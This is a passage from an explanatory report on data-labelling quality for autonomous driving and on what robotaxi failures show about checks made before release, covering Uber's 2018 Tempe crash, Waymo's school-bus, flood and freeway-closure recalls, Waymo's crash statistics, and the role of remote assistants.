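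Three years later, Saeeda and colleagues heard similar complaints. In 16 of 19 interviews, people brought up gaps in how corner cases were handled. Instructions that cover every exception become too long to follow, while short ones leave annotators guessing. Teams were unsure whether a construction worker or a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian. An annotator who decides that construction workers do not count may leave everyone in a yellow vest unlabelled.

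Limited money and time make this worse. Participants said that annotators sometimes skip difficult cases to meet their quotas, and that one team cut its manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%. One participant estimated that fixing errors caused by a tight budget had cost three times as much as labelling properly would have. These are individual recollections, and the researchers did not inspect the datasets. Skipping difficult cases would be especially harmful, because it would make corner cases rarer in the labels than in the recordings.

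Saeeda and colleagues sorted the errors into 18 types, grouped under completeness, accuracy and consistency. They started with 64 candidates and dropped any that came up three times or fewer in the interviews. Practitioners found the list useful for training new staff and reviewing suppliers. Its drawback as a checklist for corner cases is that it would leave out a serious problem that only two people had noticed.

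Traceability, one of the nine properties in ISO/PAS 8800, was also a problem. One participant's team could not work out which version of the labels had caused which problem. When the labelling instructions change, part of a dataset can follow the old rules and the rest the new ones. Without a record of which version each batch followed, auditors cannot later tell a careless annotator from one who correctly followed earlier instructions.

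### Deciding when there is enough data

Neither set of interviews produced a rule for when a dataset is large enough. Carmakers in the Swedish study wanted suppliers to define clearer measures of quality, but a supplier said these were very hard to come up with. Without a definition of success for the model, annotation staff could not say how precise the labels had to be.

Budget largely determines how much data teams label and how carefully. The Swedish engineers said they had to choose between many cheap labels and fewer careful ones, with costs rising steeply as quality goes up. Model performance also improves more slowly as a team adds data, which gives the team a reason to stop, but average performance can level off long before the training set contains enough road workers. Some teams in the later study could label only 20% of their recordings, so a company could record a corner case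 and never add it to the training set.

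## What robotaxi failures on public roads show about checks made before release

A team that stops collecting data when its budget runs out will discover some of the remaining gaps only after release. Two US federal agencies publish records of robotaxi failures. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and can obtain a company's internal data. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees safety recalls and publishes the report that the manufacturer files for each one. In a robotaxi recall, the company usually updates the software or restricts where the vehicles drive, so they seldom go to a workshop.

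Five questions help connect a failure with the checks made before release: could the developer have foreseen the situation, was it within the operational design domain (ODD), did the developer have data on it, had anyone tested it, and did the first fix work?

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise. Its radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The table uses the timeline from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

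| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
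| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changes of class did so much harm because the software predicted an object's path from its class and past positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally expected vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane to continue along it. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified the person as a pedestrian. The woman was walking toward the car's lane the whole time, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this.

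When the software finally predicted a collision, it waited one second before slowing the car. Uber had programmed this pause before emergency braking because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for nothing. Uber had also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 40 metres to stop, and it had about 22 metres left. The software was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent a crash, so after the pause it slowed the car gently, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

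The situation was foreseeable. Test drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's training prepared them for this. The situation was also within Uber's testing limits, which allowed night driving and speeds up to 45 mph. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but this is limited evidence of safety. By the 3/n bound, even 50,000 independent trips without such a crash would be compatible with a rate of one crash in about 17,000 trips. Test drivers were also there to prevent crashes, so the trips did not test the software alone.

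Uber's cameras recorded continuously, so the company probably had recordings of people crossing away from crosswalks. No public document appears to show how many examples of people pushing bicycles were in its training data, or whether Uber had tested the software on any. One guess is that a shortage of such examples caused the unstable classification. More data would have solved only part of the problem, since engineers had designed the software to discard an object's history. A perception test that scored single frames would have counted the misclassifications but not shown how they affected the predicted path.

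Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history, to treat jaywalking as a possible goal and to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new version recognized the pedestrian at 88 metres and stopped the car in time. The simulation is a useful regression test, but it covers one case that the engineers already knew about.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the supervisor's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The software's faults therefore only partly explain the death.

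### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until it has finished loading. Waymo operates on city streets during school hours, so this situation was foreseeable and within its operational design domain (ODD).

In its December 2025 recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release of 20 August. Waymo's cars already had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

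Waymo did not say whether it had tested the August release on stopped school buses. Such a test would have missed the fault if it ended when the car stopped, because the car slowed or stopped as it should and then moved off too early.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October after media reports about a car in Atlanta. The Atlanta incident led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from the cameras on its buses. The district's bus drivers had not reported any violations, a district police official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district eventually documented 19 violations, including one in which the car stopped briefly and then drove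 on while a student was crossing, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district asked the company to stop driving while students were being picked up and dropped off, but Waymo refused. When Waymo decided to file the recall in early December, its chief safety officer acknowledged that the cars' "behavior should be better", according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

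### The data collection in Austin

In December the district helped Waymo collect data by providing a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars for a session of about four hours. Waymo told The Independent that the work covered various light patterns and conditions, and that its cars' performance had improved materially.

A district official counted two or three more violations after the session, and the total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. WIRED reported in March 2026 that the district's attempt to help had not worked. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told the Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because one version of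 the software drives the whole fleet and passes many more school buses than any one person does. But a company that can update every car at once should be able to correct a known mistake faster than thousands of separate drivers could.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a violation on 12 January with a different immediate cause. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from an office, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

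### Why the violations continued

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

The fix may have helped despite NHTSA's finding. The update was completed about eight weeks after the first known case, and the new inquiry began another 51 weeks later. If the cars had met the same number of school buses each week and the update had made no difference, about 86% of the incidents would have come after it. A share just over half would then mean that the update had greatly reduced the rate of incidents.

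But if nearly all the later incidents happened before March, the fair comparison is between the eight weeks before the update and about 15 weeks after it. If the update had no effect, about 65% of all the incidents would then fall after it, so a share of 60% would mean hardly any improvement. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the public version of NHTSA's filing does not include the total number of incidents. Fleet growth and school holidays also complicate the calculation.

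The evidence suggests that the violations had more than one cause. The update stopped the software from prioritizing other vehicles' progress over waiting for the bus, but it could not prevent a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the original defect, so other violations may have had different causes. However, some violations never led to a citation, so the defect may have caused more than 12.

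As another possible explanation, Koopman speculates that end-to-end training may make sophisticated behavior easier to produce but bad habits harder to remove, because engineers have to work out which new examples would change them. Waymo explains the original fault without this idea, attributing it to a conflict between two functions, but its explanation covers only that fault.

The December data may also not have reached the cars by January, since labeling, retraining and testing take time. The recordings may instead have differed too much from real traffic, because buses in a parking lot have no impatient drivers behind them and no children crossing. Nobody has published evidence for either explanation. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March, and NHTSA's inquiry is still at an early stage.

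### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The software detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed the car and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads.

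A detector of unfamiliar conditions would have added little in this case, because the software had already detected the water and the error was in how the car responded. Floods were also foreseeable. Two months earlier, Waymo had presented a simulated flooded cul-de-sac as an example of what its World Model could produce. But a cul-de-sac is a slow street, and the defect involved faster roads. Waymo has not disclosed whether it had simulated a flood on a faster road, or how many flooded roads its fleet had recorded.

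Waymo first narrowed the ODD. On the day of the incident, it began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. Restricting the cars is quick and probably effective when heavy rain is forecast, but it works less well for a burst water main, which weather forecasts can't predict.

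### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway failures show that fixing one form of a problem can fail to prevent another. The first failures were in Phoenix in April 2026, when its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones six times, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones.

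Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. If the software did not recognize the cones, the developer needs to improve its perception, perhaps with more training examples, but more labelled cones may not help if it recognized them and drove through anyway. Waymo's update addressed both possible causes, and the cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

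The update did not prevent further incidents in closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company soon ended freeway trips nationwide. In November, Waymo issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, with no permanent remedy yet. Waymo had listed freeways as part of its ODD in August, but they are outside it for now.

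Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven incidents. Such incidents were still too frequent for California after the June update. Without the number of freeway miles driven, outsiders cannot tell whether the update made them rarer.

A second recall that day covered cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already updated the software to address this.

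Waymo's data included construction zones, which are one of the categories in the company's public dataset of rare situations. Sun and colleagues broke down the scores of four research models by category, and all four did better on construction than overall. Those models are not Waymo's product, and the test does not measure how a car behaves at a closed freeway ramp. But a developer who counted "construction" as covered could easily have overlooked the difference between roadworks on a city street and a closed lane on a freeway.

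The seven cars on 18 May also show why failures in a fleet are not independent. A human driver who misreads a row of cones makes one mistake, but identical software can repeat it in every car that arrives. The seven incidents may amount to a single observation for estimating how common such closures are, although all seven count when judging the danger to road workers.

### Which checks could have found these faults

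The table compares the four cases.

| Question | Tempe | School buses | Flooded road | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Within the ODD? | Yes | Yes | Apparently, until Waymo excluded it | Yes, while freeway service was running |
| Data available? | Probably recordings, but the training data is unknown | Unknown before December 2025 | Unknown | Construction in general, but freeway closures are unknown |
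| Tested before release? | Unknown | Unknown for the August release | Unknown on fast roads | Unknown |
| Did the first fix work? | In Uber's simulation | Not fully | Temporary restriction only | No |

Developers could have listed all of these situations before release. Checking the data against that list might still not have helped, because a category such as "school bus" or "construction" can have many examples that don't include the part of the situation where the car fails. The faults were also largely in what the software did after it detected something. Closed-loop tests with clear pass criteria therefore seem the most suitable check. A school bus test would have to run until the bus folds its stop arm, with other traffic waiting behind the car.

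The need for a particular test is easier to see after a failure. A developer has thousands of situations to test, each with many variations, and cannot know in advance that the important variation is a bus that takes unusually long to load. But when an update changes how the software predicts other vehicles' intentions, it is reasonable to retest every situation where the car has to wait for another vehicle.

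### Waymo's crash record

Recalls record only failures, so a fair assessment also has to count the driving that went well. Waymo's crash record is much better than its recall history might suggest, with a reported 95% reduction in serious crashes over more than 270 million miles.

Waymo divides its crashes by its miles and compares the result with a rate for human drivers in the areas where it operates. The human rate comes mainly from police records and traffic estimates. Many minor crashes are never reported to police, so comparisons of minor crashes depend on a correction for unreported ones. Serious crashes are less likely to go unreported, so comparisons of them are more reliable.

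The reduction is based on only about three serious crashes, against an expected 58, but even allowing for chance it is probably between 85% and 99%. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* lists similar earlier figures from the company, with 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. A different benchmark could change the percentage, but the benchmark would have to be very wrong for Waymo's record to be worse than that of human drivers.

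The record reflects the whole service, including its maps, restrictions and remote assistants, so it cannot show how much the checks on training data contributed. It is also weak evidence about deaths, because human driving would have led to only about three deaths in that many miles at the average American rate.

An average can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose school buses account for 0.1% of the serious crashes that human drivers have. If a robotaxi were ten times as dangerous as a person around school buses and had 95% fewer crashes everywhere else, its overall rate would be

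0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.06

of the human rate. The company could still report a 94% reduction. These numbers are invented, and Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus defect, but they show why a good crash rate does not settle whether the cars are safe around school buses. A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count.

The most relevant comparison would be how often Waymo's cars and human drivers illegally pass the buses they meet. Waymo's safety board reviewed the rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the filing does not include those rates.

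On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, according to NHTSA. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Breitenstein and colleagues' classification of corner cases uses a person stepping out from behind a parked vehicle as a standard example. The situation was therefore foreseeable, but even a driver who did everything right might have hit the child.

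### Remote assistants and corner cases

Koopman argues that the robotaxi industry has already given up on training its software to handle every corner case. There are too many kinds, as the heavy-tail argument predicts, so companies have people help when the software is unsure. Koopman has no objection to this if the companies do it safely, and does not think robotaxis are currently viable for general use without it. Companies tend to describe remote assistants as advisers, but in Koopman's view their decisions are essential to safety. Four things have to go right:

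1. The car has to recognize that it needs help.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the request. For example, a person lying on the ground may have tripped, or the car may have hit them.
3. The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem.
4. The assistant has to give the right answer, because the car often has no way to notice a wrong one. Companies therefore need to train, qualify and monitor their assistants.

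In the Austin incident of 12 January, the car asked for help while standing still, so the remote assistant had some time to answer. The incident failed the fourth requirement, and perhaps also the second if the assistant had a poor view of the bus. In the flood, the car detected the danger and drove on, and Waymo's filing mentions no request for help. The June update for construction zones concerns the third requirement, because it let remote assistants do more to help a car that had already entered a zone.

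The Uber crash shows how little a human supervisor in the car helps without warning. The software gave no alert when it first predicted the collision. It gave one a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact.

Koopman writes that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure to meet one of these four requirements. That is true mainly because the first requirement is so broad. Any confident mistake by the software counts as a failure to ask for help, even if correcting the software would be the better remedy. The list is more useful for deciding what to test than for classifying incidents.

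Tests of the software alone do not check the remote assistants' judgment. To show with 95% confidence that assistants misjudge fewer than one school bus in 1,000, a company would need them to answer about 3,000 independent test questions without an error. The questions would have to include difficult views, and the assistants should not know which questions are tests. Waymo does not appear to have published an error rate for its assistants.

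Koopman also warns that an event such as a power outage could make many cars ask for help at once. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, 25 assistants would be busy. If the traffic lights failed and every car asked once every five minutes, the company would need 300. Without enough assistants, cars would have to wait, possibly in the middle of intersections.

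### Limits of evidence from the road

Evidence from public roads comes too late to fix the software before its release. Uber changed how its software tracked pedestrians only after a woman had died in Tempe. Nobody was hurt in the other cases, but the cars had already exposed students and road workers to danger. The evidence can improve the next release if the developer works out which check failed as well as which behavior to correct.

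The public also learns about only some failures. Austin's district reviewed the video from its bus cameras only because of an incident in another state, and a district without cameras might have found nothing. Waymo appears in most of these cases partly because it has by far the most driverless cars, so a smaller company with no recalls may have had fewer chances to fail.

Failures that recur are also more likely to lead to a recall because they are easy to recognize as defects, while a strange event that happens once may never lead to one. These four cases therefore do not show that most failures are foreseeable. There could also be many different rare, surprising failures that seldom appear in recall records.

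Manufacturers write their own recall reports and can keep them brief. Waymo left NHTSA's field for the cause of the defect blank in its filings on school buses, flooding and the construction zones of spring 2026. Other parts of the filings explain some of what went wrong, but none describes the training data or the tests the software passed before release. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Waymo had too few recordings of stopped school buses, or had plenty but tested the August release on too few of them.
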